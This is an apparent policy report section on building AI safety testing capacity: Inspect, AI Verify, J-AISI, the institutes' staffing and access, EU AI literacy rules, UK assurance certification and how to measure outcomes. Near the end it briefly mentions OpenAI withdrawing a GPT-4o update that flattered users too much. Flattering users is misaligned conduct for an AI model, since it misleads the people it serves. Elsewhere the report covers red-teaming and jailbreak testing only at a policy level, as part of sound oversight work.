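A twenty-person firm that summarises hospital letters can download Inspect, AISI's free software for evaluating models, even though it will never get weekly meetings with AISI. An Inspect test has a set of questions, a procedure for putting them to the model, and a method for scoring the answers. The firm could load its letters, have its model summarise each one, and automatically compare the drugs and doses in the summary with a clinician's list. It can rerun the test when it changes the model.

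Inspect saves an engineer from spending weeks writing her own testing software, which would probably contain mistakes. But she still has to supply the letters and decide whether leaving out a painkiller is as bad as leaving out insulin.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several national safety institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect. They want it to become the industry standard, which would make it cheaper to set up a testing firm. They also expect a local workforce that knows the software to give British firms an advantage, though it may be small because anyone can learn Inspect for free. A common tool makes it easier for workers to take their skills to a new employer. But the users Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention were already testing specialists, so their use of Inspect doesn't show that ordinary developers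 have started to test their products.

Singapore's government has aimed more directly at ordinary firms. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a free tool that combines software tests with a checklist on how a firm manages its AI. The tests check, for example, whether a system treats groups of people differently and whether small changes to the input alter the result. They were designed for older systems that classify or predict, so in 2024 Singapore added Project Moonshot, a free toolkit for testing language models.

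In a 2025 pilot, Singapore matched 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants found that ready-made test data rarely suited a particular product, and that they had to decide which risks mattered before they could test for them. They also found it useful to check a product's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. The letters firm, for example, might check whether the software found every drug in the letter before checking whether the summary mentions them. The number of organisations that took part doesn't show whether deployers learned to ask better questions or simply received a report on their product.

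Japan began with written guidance. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), some of whose staff are on loan from companies, has published guides to evaluation and red-teaming for firms that develop or provide AI systems. It tried out the red-teaming methods on a prototype and added detailed procedures and sample reports to the red-teaming guide in March 2025. J-AISI reports that firms still needed specialist knowledge and a lot of trial and error to turn the guides into tests, so in September 2025 it released free software and test data that put the guides into practice.

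The following month it set up a task force of about ten companies to discuss how the software fitted their work and where it fell short. Their comments are meant to guide improvements to the software from the 2026 financial year. About 100 people attended an open meeting on the results in February 2026. This is a sensible way to teach, because a company that explains why a tool doesn't suit its product has to think about how its product could fail.

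J-AISI also runs a working group of more than 30 organisations, with subgroups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and checking whether AI systems meet standards. Each subgroup picks real uses of AI and tries out evaluations on them. In January 2026, J-AISI invited Japanese security companies to Singapore's red-teaming challenge, where they could practise attacking models alongside people from other countries. But a few dozen organisations are a tiny part of Japanese industry, and those that volunteer are probably already the most interested in safety.

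Some of J-AISI's guidance is about how a firm organises itself. A guide from March 2026 explains how to appoint a chief AI officer and includes templates for dividing up responsibilities, auditing and reporting. Another covers what to do when an AI system causes an incident. A furniture retailer with a chatbot has little use for red-teaming software, but it needs to decide who can switch the chatbot off outside office hours, and a guide can help with that provided someone with authority at the retailer reads it.

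### What the institutes need

Joint testing requires the few people who can surprise a laboratory's own experts. By J-AISI's count in March 2026, CAISI and the European Union's AI Office had about 60 staff each, less than a third of AISI's total. These figures include people who don't test models.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million for testing new systems, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If AISI spread this over three years, its annual budget would rise by about 60%.

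Money alone doesn't solve the hiring problem. The civil service normally has to fill posts through open competition, which is slow, while the specialists AISI wants are used to going from application to first day in about a week. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can exempt some appointments from open competition. Its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a pilot of "class approvals", which let AISI use this exemption to hire a small number of people for certain types of role, as long as it followed set rules that included technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported back regularly, and the Commission gradually allowed it more exemptions. The Commission has since offered the arrangement to other public bodies.

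These exemptions let AISI hire faster, but AISI still pays less than private employers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it attracts top people anyway. It may be unable to keep them, as the US military found with the pilots it trained. J-AISI has the same difficulty.

Some departures from AISI help build skill in firms. A tester who leaves for a small developer brings two or three years of practice, much more than the developer could learn from a guide. If she goes to a frontier laboratory, she joins an already strong team, and AISI has one fewer person to teach everybody else. If AISI spends the extra £120 million hiring experienced testers from METR or small AI companies, it will only move scarce people around.

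This capacity can weaken quickly, as it did at the American institute. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the government planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. By November, the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic can still learn directly from the staff if testing continues, but small developers depend on the institute's published research, so they lose the most when publication stops.

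Small developers can't learn much from American testing policy either. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but didn't release it publicly, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some technical work still comes out through partners. In October, the data company Scale partnered with the institute to publish DualChem, a set of tests for chemical risks (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

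### Can the companies now do it alone?

The published repairs are good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic changed their products because of what government testers found, but much weaker evidence that the companies could now find such weaknesses themselves. The companies wrote their own accounts, chose what to include, and have an interest in appearing cooperative. AISI's account is brief and refers readers to the companies' accounts. CAISI's parent agency credits the testing with concrete improvements and also refers readers to the companies' posts (NIST).

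Some details suggest that developers gain lasting skill. OpenAI kept AISI's jailbreaks as a test set, and its protections for ChatGPT Agent drew on earlier work against biological misuse. Anthropic's redesign would help against attacks that nobody had tried. But government testers kept finding new weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers even after release, and AISI has found dozens of weaknesses across the frontier models it tested before release. OpenAI's safeguards had also been through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, so a lack of effort doesn't explain what the company missed.

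A fall in the number of weaknesses AISI finds would not show whether a company had learned from the testing. If AISI finds twelve weaknesses in one model and four in the next, the company may have learned to find the other eight itself, but AISI may also have had less time, or the remaining weaknesses may have been harder to spot. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how long AISI spent on each model and which weaknesses the company had found before AISI started. The companies could publish both without describing any attacks.

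It may also be a mistake to want laboratories to do all their own testing, because a company's testers will always share some of their colleagues' assumptions. Outside testing need not weaken a company's own skills, just as an audit doesn't make a hospital's accountants unable to do their jobs. Laboratories could reasonably aim to find the ordinary weaknesses themselves so that government specialists can look for unusual ones. By that standard, CAISI's discovery in ChatGPT Agent was a success, but OpenAI should be able to catch the kind of faulty settings that AISI found in its products next time.

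### When access depends on goodwill

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked American laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Less than a month earlier, Anthropic had declined to submit another model for testing (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House reversed its decision in October (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*), and AISI got its access back after 17 days.

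Some models could have gone on sale within seventeen days without AISI's testers seeing them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a legal right to access among ten gaps in Britain's approach. The committee of MPs also points out that a company can choose not to report incidents, or carry on as planned when its own safety assessment differs from AISI's.

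A less visible danger is that an institute might soften its findings to stay on good terms with developers. AISI needs access to developers' models, and OpenAI and Microsoft have put money into its research fund, the Alignment Project. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered up to £200 million in free use of their models to a new British biosecurity laboratory, announced alongside AISI's extra funding. There is no evidence that any of this has changed a test result, but AISI reports its most serious findings privately, so the public could not easily tell if it had.

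The American institute also faces pressure from its own government. Some of its staff have had to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A laboratory may be less willing to reveal how its safeguards work if it thinks the information will reach politicians.

The best argument for cooperation is that nobody could have ordered most of what happened in the summer of 2025. Although a law can require a company to hand over a model, it can hardly require engineers to build special versions of their safeguards, explain their design, and meet the testers every week. Anthropic says that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries, and both companies found ongoing work more useful than a single test before launch. A company that treated AISI as an opponent would probably hand over the minimum, and its engineers would learn less.

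The companies also have their own reasons to want public testing. OpenAI has called for the US government to lead the evaluation of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI, arguing that no individual state has the same expertise and access. OpenAI would clearly prefer one national system to many state ones, but a national system would also give it better testers.

A legal right to access would still be worth having as a minimum, with deeper access left to agreement. It would protect AISI if a company lost interest, but would help less in a repeat of September, when the obstacle was a request from the government of the country where the laboratories are based.

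## Do legal duties and professional standards make firms acquire expertise?

Legal duties and respected qualifications give firms a reason to pay for expertise even without a subsidy to lower the cost. A law giving AISI the right to test models would still let companies decide how many safety staff to employ. European lawmakers have gone further and written duties about staff competence into law. Britain is trying to create a recognised profession of people who check AI systems, in the hope that customers will ask for them.

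### How a duty changes what a firm buys

The firm that summarises hospital letters turned down a £10,000 course in testing because it would have borne only £8,000 of the harm the course would have prevented. Suppose a new law requires such firms to have competent testers, and inspectors catch one in ten of the firms that break it and fine them £50,000 each. An untrained firm would then pay an average of £5,000 in fines on top of the £8,000, so skipping the course would cost it £13,000, which is more than the price of the course.

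This assumes that inspectors can recognise a competent tester. If they accept any certificate, the firm has a third option, which is to buy a £500 online module that doesn't cover drugs or doses.

| What the firm does | Training | Harm it bears | Expected fine | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0 | £8,000 | £5,000 | £13,000 |
| Takes the testing course | £10,000 | £0 | £0 | £10,000 |
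| Buys the online module | £500 | £8,000 | £0 | £8,500 |

The firm buys the module, and its summaries are as bad as before. A bigger fine wouldn't help, because the module protects the firm from fines just as well as the course does. Officials would have to make the certificate harder to earn, inspect the product itself, or make the firm pay for more of the harm.

A law can't create specialists at short notice either. If a 1% rise in pay attracts only 0.2% more people, as in the earlier example of a scarce skill, employers who must hire 10% more specialists have to raise pay by 50%. Firms and their customers pay for this, whereas taxpayers would pay for a subsidy. Firms that can't afford the higher pay will probably give the job title to someone they already employ. Duties should therefore work better for skills that firms can teach quickly, such as checking a chatbot's answers, than for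 a senior researcher's judgement.

A qualification gives firms a reason to acquire expertise if customers prefer products tested by qualified people. A clinic that can't compare AI summarising tools itself can ask whether a qualified person tested them, and pay more for a tool that was. The clinic benefits only if qualified people test tools better than unqualified people do.

### Europe's AI literacy duty

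Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 to firms that provide or deploy any AI system with a connection to the EU. The original wording, quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), gave all these firms the same duty, whether they were a furniture retailer with a chatbot or a frontier laboratory. They had to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating AI for them. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm.

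The Act did not define "sufficient". According to interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, the European Commission chose not to define literacy more closely either, which left organisations unsure how to comply. The Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* did warn firms, though, that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough, and that high-risk systems might need additional measures.

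The Commission's AI Office keeps a list of examples of how organisations have taught their staff about AI. Other firms can borrow ideas from it, but it can't show how many firms changed anything. Firms also risked little by ignoring Article 4 at first, because national authorities were not due to start enforcing it until August 2026.

By then lawmakers had changed the duty. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the mandatory duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*, but the final version kept a weaker duty on firms. This change is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the first formal set of amendments to the Act, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

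*AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the text now in force. Firms must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy. They must consider what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. The Commission and national governments must help, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

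In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers argue that a strict duty would not suit every type of firm and would burden smaller ones in particular, and that AI literacy should be a priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". They refer to data on the burden but give no figures. The argument about priorities is weak. A retailer may well train its staff to get more out of AI, but it has less reason to teach them to catch errors that mostly hurt other people, and this weaker incentive is a large part of the case for a duty.

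Article 4 doesn't require firms to use a standard course, get an outside certificate or appoint an AI officer, according to the Bundesnetzagentur. The regulator recommends that firms record what they taught, for how long and to whom, but such records don't show whether anyone learned anything. It also says that if an AI system causes harm, a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of the firm's duty of care. For a firm whose product could injure someone, the risk of losing a lawsuit may be a stronger reason to train people than Article 4.

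The change probably matters less than it appears to from the two texts, because the old duty required only a firm's best efforts towards an undefined level and ended days before enforcement was due to begin.

The Act also places a more specific duty on firms that use high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An inspector could check this more easily because it concerns particular people and a particular system. But the Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems. Lawmakers explain in its preamble that complying was more burdensome than expected because the technical standards firms needed were late.

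The effect of Article 4 on training is hard to isolate because the duty reached every firm in the EU on the same day in February 2025, during a boom in AI use, and training could have risen without it. There is some evidence, though, that laws influence what firms ask for. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) cites a study by a group of British regulators suggesting that more UK buyers of AI assurance were looking to the EU Act and a New York law on hiring software when they sought services. Many of these buyers presumably operate abroad.

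### What the largest developers have promised

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) covers staff in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

In the code's safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models promise to make clear who is responsible for severe risks at each level of the company, and to give those people appropriate staff, money, computing power and information. Teams that evaluate a model must combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger they are testing for, so a team testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon needs a member who understands biology.

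These promises cover computing, access and responsibility as well as people, so they come closer than Article 4 to addressing the parts of safety capability that training courses don't provide. But the code sets no minimum number of staff, so nobody could use it to tell whether the 3.4% of staff in Olson's estimate is appropriate. Each company first decides what is appropriate, and the AI Office then has to show that the company was wrong. The AI Office needs its own specialists to do that, and it has far fewer staff than AISI.

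The companies that signed the code already had safety teams, so their signatures don't show that they hired anyone because of it. Researchers could compare the growth of those teams with the growth of Meta's, since Meta didn't sign, but one company makes a poor comparison group.

### What data protection law did

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, contains a much more specific duty. Public bodies, and firms whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale, must appoint a data protection officer with expert knowledge of the subject. The employer must give the officer the resources to keep that knowledge up to date. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss the officer for doing it.

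The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which trains and certifies people for this work, estimated in 2019 that about 500,000 organisations had registered a data protection officer. The GDPR didn't cause all of these appointments, since Germany already required many firms to have an officer. There may also be fewer officers than organisations, because one outside consultant can serve many small companies, and some officers may know very little. Still, a legal role on this scale gives people a reason to learn about data protection and gives trainers a market. The IAPP has since drawn on its experience with data protection officers to develop a course and certificate in AI governance, according to *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

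A duty like this would address the furniture retailer's main weakness. The retailer would have to make one person responsible for the chatbot, give them time to read its conversations, and protect them from a manager who doesn't want to hear about mistakes. Under Article 4, it can comply by holding a training session for everyone, without putting anyone in charge.

### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

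Britain has no equivalent of Article 4 and has mostly left AI to the regulators of individual sectors. In September 2025, DSIT set out to improve the supply of expertise with its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which describes four problems that hold back outside firms that check AI systems.

- **Quality.** Buyers can't tell how good a service is. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but none comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service. DSIT also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm.
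- **Skills.** Assessors need some mixture of machine learning, law, governance and knowledge of the client's industry, and nobody has settled which mixture. Small assurance firms in particular struggle to attract and keep people who have it.
- **Access to information.** An assessor may need training data, a model's parameters or records of how the client monitors it. Clients worry about revealing trade secrets, and some don't know what to hand over.
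- **Innovation.** New models need new tests, but investors have weak incentives to fund them, and there are few places where assessors and developers can work on them together.

A DSIT study with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. Miller, a practitioner who spoke to ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, for *Where will AI assurance skills come from?*, says there is no university course and people have to teach themselves, partly by following software companies on LinkedIn and going to their product demonstrations. Those companies have an obvious interest in promoting their products.

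DSIT then considered three ways to guarantee quality.

| Model | What receives approval | Main obstacle, according to DSIT |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person | Depends on courses and agreed skills that are still missing |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Slow, costly and hard to update as methods improve |
| Accreditation | An assurance firm | Too few technical standards to judge firms against |

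DSIT decided to start with schemes that certify or register people. Certification usually involves taking a course and passing an exam, while for registration, an industry body assesses the skills and experience someone already has. DSIT's example is the UK Cyber Security Council, which has written a professional standard for its field and divided the work into specialisms.

DSIT cites the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of computer products, to explain why it did not start with methods. Approval took six months to a year on average, during which an AI developer might release several new models, and the cost kept many firms out. DSIT also thought existing efforts to accredit firms were too limited to improve quality much in the near term. UKAS, for example, was already running a pilot for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard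 for how an organisation manages AI.

The choice is reasonable, but auditors would be certified to use the same unsettled methods that made DSIT reluctant to certify processes. DSIT partly accepts this, since it says that creating a regulated profession immediately would be premature. It wanted a consortium to begin with a voluntary code of ethics, a skills and competencies framework, and a map of the information that assessors need. Certification or registration would come later, perhaps starting with auditors, whose part of the market is relatively mature.

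In the roadmap, the government also promised £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new ways of finding and dealing with the risks of highly capable AI. The fund's first round was due to open in spring 2026. DSIT's earlier Fairness Innovation Challenge was much smaller, giving just over £500,000 to four teams working on bias.

### What Britain had delivered by late 2026

The government announced the consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it. Its other members include UKAS, the national standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. BCS's *AI assurance* sets out five strands of work, on skills, ethics and registration, access to information, data standards, and the future of the profession. Each strand has something to produce in the first year, so the code of ethics and the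 skills framework should arrive by about mid-2027.

techUK's *One year on*, written for a 2026 event to take stock of the roadmap, still lists the lack of an agreed competency framework and unclear career pathways among the industry's problems. It also reports the launch of a Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory, to meet the innovation fund's objectives. The centre is meant to ground AI assurance in measurement science and get reliable tools to market faster. That could help with the problem the roadmap left open, because examiners can much better test an auditor's skill with a method once people agree that the method works.

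The consortium's one large advantage over a training subsidy is that it costs little and could influence every firm that buys assurance. But a voluntary code applies only to those who choose to sign it. Until a regulator, an insurer or a big customer insists on qualified auditors, an assurance firm can carry on as before without spending anything on skills.

### From £1 billion to £18.8 billion

The government also expects assurance to become a large industry. In 2024, the consultancy Frontier Economics estimated for DSIT that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing 12,572 people and adding £1.01 billion to the economy.

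Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in assurance. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are firms whose main business is something else, and 33 are companies that use AI and do assurance in-house. The count leaves out non-profits and universities, so it would exclude a British equivalent of METR. The firms sell products and services ranging from advice and training to technical testing tools. The £1.01 billion figure is therefore a poor estimate of spending on independent testing.

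An earlier government study found 17 specialised firms, and DSIT takes the rise to 84 as a sign of rapid growth. Some of the increase may be real, but two studies of a new industry can easily differ in which firms they count.

The first forecast for 2035 was £6.53 billion. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* explains that this assumes the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of its present problems persist. But in his foreword to DSIT's report, the minister, Peter Kyle, says that the market could pass £6.53 billion "if action is taken", which is inconsistent with the forecast's assumption.

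Ten months later, the roadmap put the potential at over £18.8 billion by 2035 "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". It doesn't show how officials calculated this. The condition concerns the use of AI in general, not just the assurance market, and DSIT had earlier described assurance as a derivative product, which people buy more of as they use more AI. The higher forecast may therefore rest mainly on an assumption about how fast AI will spread.

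The table shows how much the industry would have to grow after 2024 to meet each forecast, and how many workers it would need if output per worker stayed at the 2024 level of about £80,000.

| Forecast for 2035 | Growth needed each year | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| £6.53 billion | 18.5% | 81,000 |
| £18.8 billion | 30.4% | 234,000 |

Inflation and automated testing would both reduce the number of workers needed to reach the forecast £18.8 billion. But even if each worker produced three times as much, the industry would need about 78,000 people, six times its 2024 workforce, and it already says it can't find staff. The forecast is therefore better read as an ambition. Reaching it wouldn't prove that AI had become safer, because sales of worthless certificates can also grow by 30% a year.

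### The case for certifying auditors now

Suppose a careful audit of a summarising tool costs £15,000 to carry out and is worth £20,000 to a clinic, while a careless one costs £2,000 and is worth £4,000. Half of all auditors are careful, but the clinic can't tell which. It will pay at most £12,000, the average value of the two. Careful auditors would lose at least £3,000 on every job, so they leave the market or start doing careless audits. Once clinics realise this, they offer no more than £4,000, which is too little to cover the cost of a careful audit.

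Economists call this adverse selection. A certificate that only careful auditors could earn would solve it, because clinics would pay those auditors up to £20,000. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts, nearly all of whom saw some benefit in certification or accreditation. Many thought it would help assessors show clients the quality of their work. Researchers at Imperial College London want certification schemes for firms that check AI in defence and security, where a shortage of in-house knowledge is one of the main barriers to using AI.

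The public may already assume such checks exist. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of people wrongly believed AI tools need a certificate before they go on sale.

### The case for waiting

A certificate solves adverse selection only if careless auditors can't get one, and in AI it is hard to write an exam that they would fail. An interviewee in *Going pro?* said that the methods for evaluating AI agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. Someone who qualified by testing chatbots would have to relearn most of the job to test agents, but nobody could tell that from the certificate. A general certificate could also give its holder false confidence. An auditor with no experience of hospitals might approve the letters tool without realising that a missing dose of insulin matters more than a misspelt street name.

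Interviewees also thought that existing standards reward paperwork. One auditor said that a firm can comply with some parts of ISO/IEC 42001 by doing either the bare minimum or an enormous amount, so customers learn very little from knowing that a firm complies. Others in the industry like the standard. Jennifer Appleton, managing director of ISO Quality Services, told ISMS.online in *Can the UK create a multibillion-pound AI assurance sector?* that it helps businesses demonstrate trust and ethical responsibility as well as compliance. Both may be right, because a standard can reassure customers even when it is easy to meet, and this is what worries the auditor.

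New York City's Local Law 144 shows the problem with prescribing one method too early. It requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, based on the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. A tool that ignored every application and picked one candidate in five at random would select about 20% of men and 20% of women, so it would score an almost perfect ratio of 1 despite being useless. Some interviewees still valued the law because it made audits normal. Others feared that weak standards would turn assurance into a formality and damage the profession's reputation.

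Interviewees couldn't agree on who should issue the certificates, and many suggested their own organisation. The same conflict of interest arises in Britain, where BCS had called for registration of AI assurance professionals before it came to lead the consortium. A professional body gains members and influence from a new profession. BCS may still be right, and it has experience that a government department lacks, but somebody else should check whether its certificate predicts good work.

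Experienced people may not want a certificate because, as one interviewee pointed out, many already have a lot of expertise and don't need another qualification. If they don't get certified, the certificate could become a sign that its holder is a beginner. Tom McNamara, chief executive of Atoro, told ISMS.online that DSIT's plan depends on "a dangerous assumption" that the right people are available to build the framework. METR and the laboratories are trying to hire the same scarce specialists, and laboratory jobs pay much more than committee work.

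### Where certification makes most sense

Groves and colleagues use car safety to argue that companies can lead and the law can follow. An engineer at Volvo designed the three-point seatbelt in 1959, and the company gave up its patent rights and ran crash tests to show that the belt worked. British law spread the method once there was good evidence for it, requiring manufacturers to fit seatbelts from 1965 and drivers to wear them from 1983. Groves and colleagues also mention Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software to cheat emissions tests, as a reminder that a company's own checks need outside enforcement.

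By this reasoning, governments should first certify people in checks that are already well established. *Going pro?* counts many tests for bias in older, predictive systems as well established. Tests for whether a frontier model might deceive its developers are still far from that stage.

Firms also differ in how much they need auditors to be certified. A frontier laboratory that hires METR can judge the quality of its work, so it doesn't need a certificate to tell good testers from bad. A clinic or a furniture retailer can't, which makes it more likely to buy a worthless audit. Lawmakers who require outside audits of frontier laboratories can't easily check the results either. They might do better to make auditors publish their methods, so that other specialists can criticise them.

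Groves and colleagues recommend modular certificates, with separate tracks for different specialisms, and one interviewee wanted separate levels for newcomers and experienced staff. Two interviewees wanted regulators to be able to act against people who break professional rules. An expiry date would also help, because auditors would have to learn new methods. The exam should be practical. An examiner could give candidates two days with a summarising tool that has twenty known faults and count how many they find. The following year's exam could use different faults.

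## How can a government tell whether a scheme made firms safer?

Government-funded training prevents harm only if it produces trained people, teaches them something new, and leads their employers to change how they work. For example, an auditor who finds 18 of 20 planted faults in an exam is clearly skilled, but her clients' products get safer only if the clients fix the faults she finds in them.

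### From money spent to harm avoided

Suppose 400 small firms that sell AI tools to clinics each claim £2,500 towards a £10,000 course in model testing, at a public cost of £1 million. Officials could measure the result at several points.

| Result | Number | Public cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that train an engineer | 400 | £2,500 |
| Firms that would not have done so without the grant | 200 | £5,000 |
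| Engineers at those 200 firms who learn to spot missing drugs | 120 | £8,300 |
| Engineers who learn this and also get time to test every release | 60 | £16,700 |

If each of the 60 engineers prevents £40,000 of harm, as in the earlier example, the total is £2.4 million. The 200 extra courses cost £2 million, including the firms' share, so the scheme is worth having, although the time spent on testing reduces the gain. If only 40 engineers got time to test, the benefit would fall to £1.6 million, less than the courses cost. There would be 400 claims in both cases, so officials who counted only claims couldn't tell them apart.

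Most official reporting covers only the first row. Britain's science department counts completed AI courses, and Singapore's government counts the researchers it has lent to firms. The evaluation of Singapore's T-Up secondments goes much further by making a matched comparison of revenue and research spending, but growth in these doesn't necessarily mean that a firm is safe.

Philanthropic programmes tend to report on careers and publications. MATS's 2024 survey of former participants found that 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on the online forum LessWrong. Some 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend, which suggests that some of the money did not change who took part.

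*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a staff member at the funder Coefficient Giving, relies on a similar survey from 2023. Of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 60% named a programme the funder supported as one of the four biggest influences on their careers. The post acknowledges that the funder ran the survey itself and found some respondents through the programmes. The survey also provides little information about people who took part in a programme and then went into other work.

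### What officials could measure instead

A skill test is the most direct check on a course. Officials could give a retailer's staff 30 chatbot replies, nine of them wrong, before the course and a different 30 afterwards. That would be better than asking employers to rate their staff, as the British skills survey did. But the scores may overstate how many errors staff catch at work, because people find more errors when they know to look for them than when they have 200 replies to read in a morning.

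Counting safety staff is easy, but the result depends on which jobs are included, as Olson's estimate showed, and a firm can raise it by changing job titles. A firm whose AI agents run tests overnight may also do more testing with fewer people. A government could also measure the share of a laboratory's published research that is about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a post from January 2026, does this but describes the connection between that share and what really matters as dubious.

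The quality of a firm's evaluations bears more directly on whether its products are safe. An expert could judge whether the firm tested for the right dangers, tried hard to bring out the model's full abilities, and allowed enough time. Time is the easiest of these to record, and it seems to be getting shorter. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

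Some safety practices take judgement to assess. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit grades AI companies, includes a survey question on whether a company trained its latest model to excel at dangerous tasks and then tested it. OpenAI answered that it had not done this for GPT-5.5 but had tested a version trained only to be helpful, which it considers appropriate for a model whose parameters it doesn't release. A yes-or-no score would treat this reasoned choice the same as negligence.

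Evaluators can learn a lot about a firm's working routines from how fast it repairs a reported flaw, because somebody has to receive the report, understand it and have the authority to act. But a good team may look slow, because it leaves only the hard flaws for outsiders to find, and those take longer to repair. To compare firms on the same flaw, evaluators could pick one in a popular open-weight model and report it on the same day to every firm that builds on that model.

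Firms' own answers are a poor measure of how well they would respond to an emergency. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether, in the past year, they had tested their ability to replace a model worldwide within 12 hours and whether they had held an emergency drill. Z.ai, a Chinese developer with an overall grade of D−, ticked every box. OpenAI ticked none and instead described its arrangements, including its withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much. Counting ticks would rank Z.ai above OpenAI based only on Z.ai's own claims.

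Incident rates are the closest measure of harm, but they can rise even when harm falls. Suppose a summarising tool leaves a drug out of 40 letters in every 10,000, and staff notice five of these mistakes. After training, the tool leaves a drug out of only 20 letters but staff notice 15, so reported incidents triple although harm has halved. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend collecting reports of harm after release, since even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent all of it. Such reports help reveal new problems, but someone independent would have to read a random sample of letters from each firm to compare them. For frontier laboratories, the worst incidents may never have happened, so there is no rate to compare.

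### What outside scores can miss

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House between 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator the documents showed the company had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

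OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%. Wang and colleagues published their reasons and evidence for every score, so anyone can check them. But the scores measure what companies publish, which is sometimes very different from what they do.

The indicator closest to safety capability is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection scored the point. OpenAI and Anthropic employ many safety staff but didn't score it, because the researchers found no public document that met their standard. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their models from theft, but a company may have good reasons not to describe its security.

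Other scores are too generous. The average for labelling AI-made images and audio was 92%, partly because companies that make neither got the points automatically. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of sexual exploitation. With so few companies, one disputed score can also change an average a lot. Wang and colleagues give the average for protecting models as 17% in one place and 23% in another, only because Palantir gets zero in their text and full marks in their chart.

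The study can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74% on average, and the other companies scored 41%. Members may have learned something from the forum, but companies that already did this work had more reason to join. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to require public reports on what each company did.

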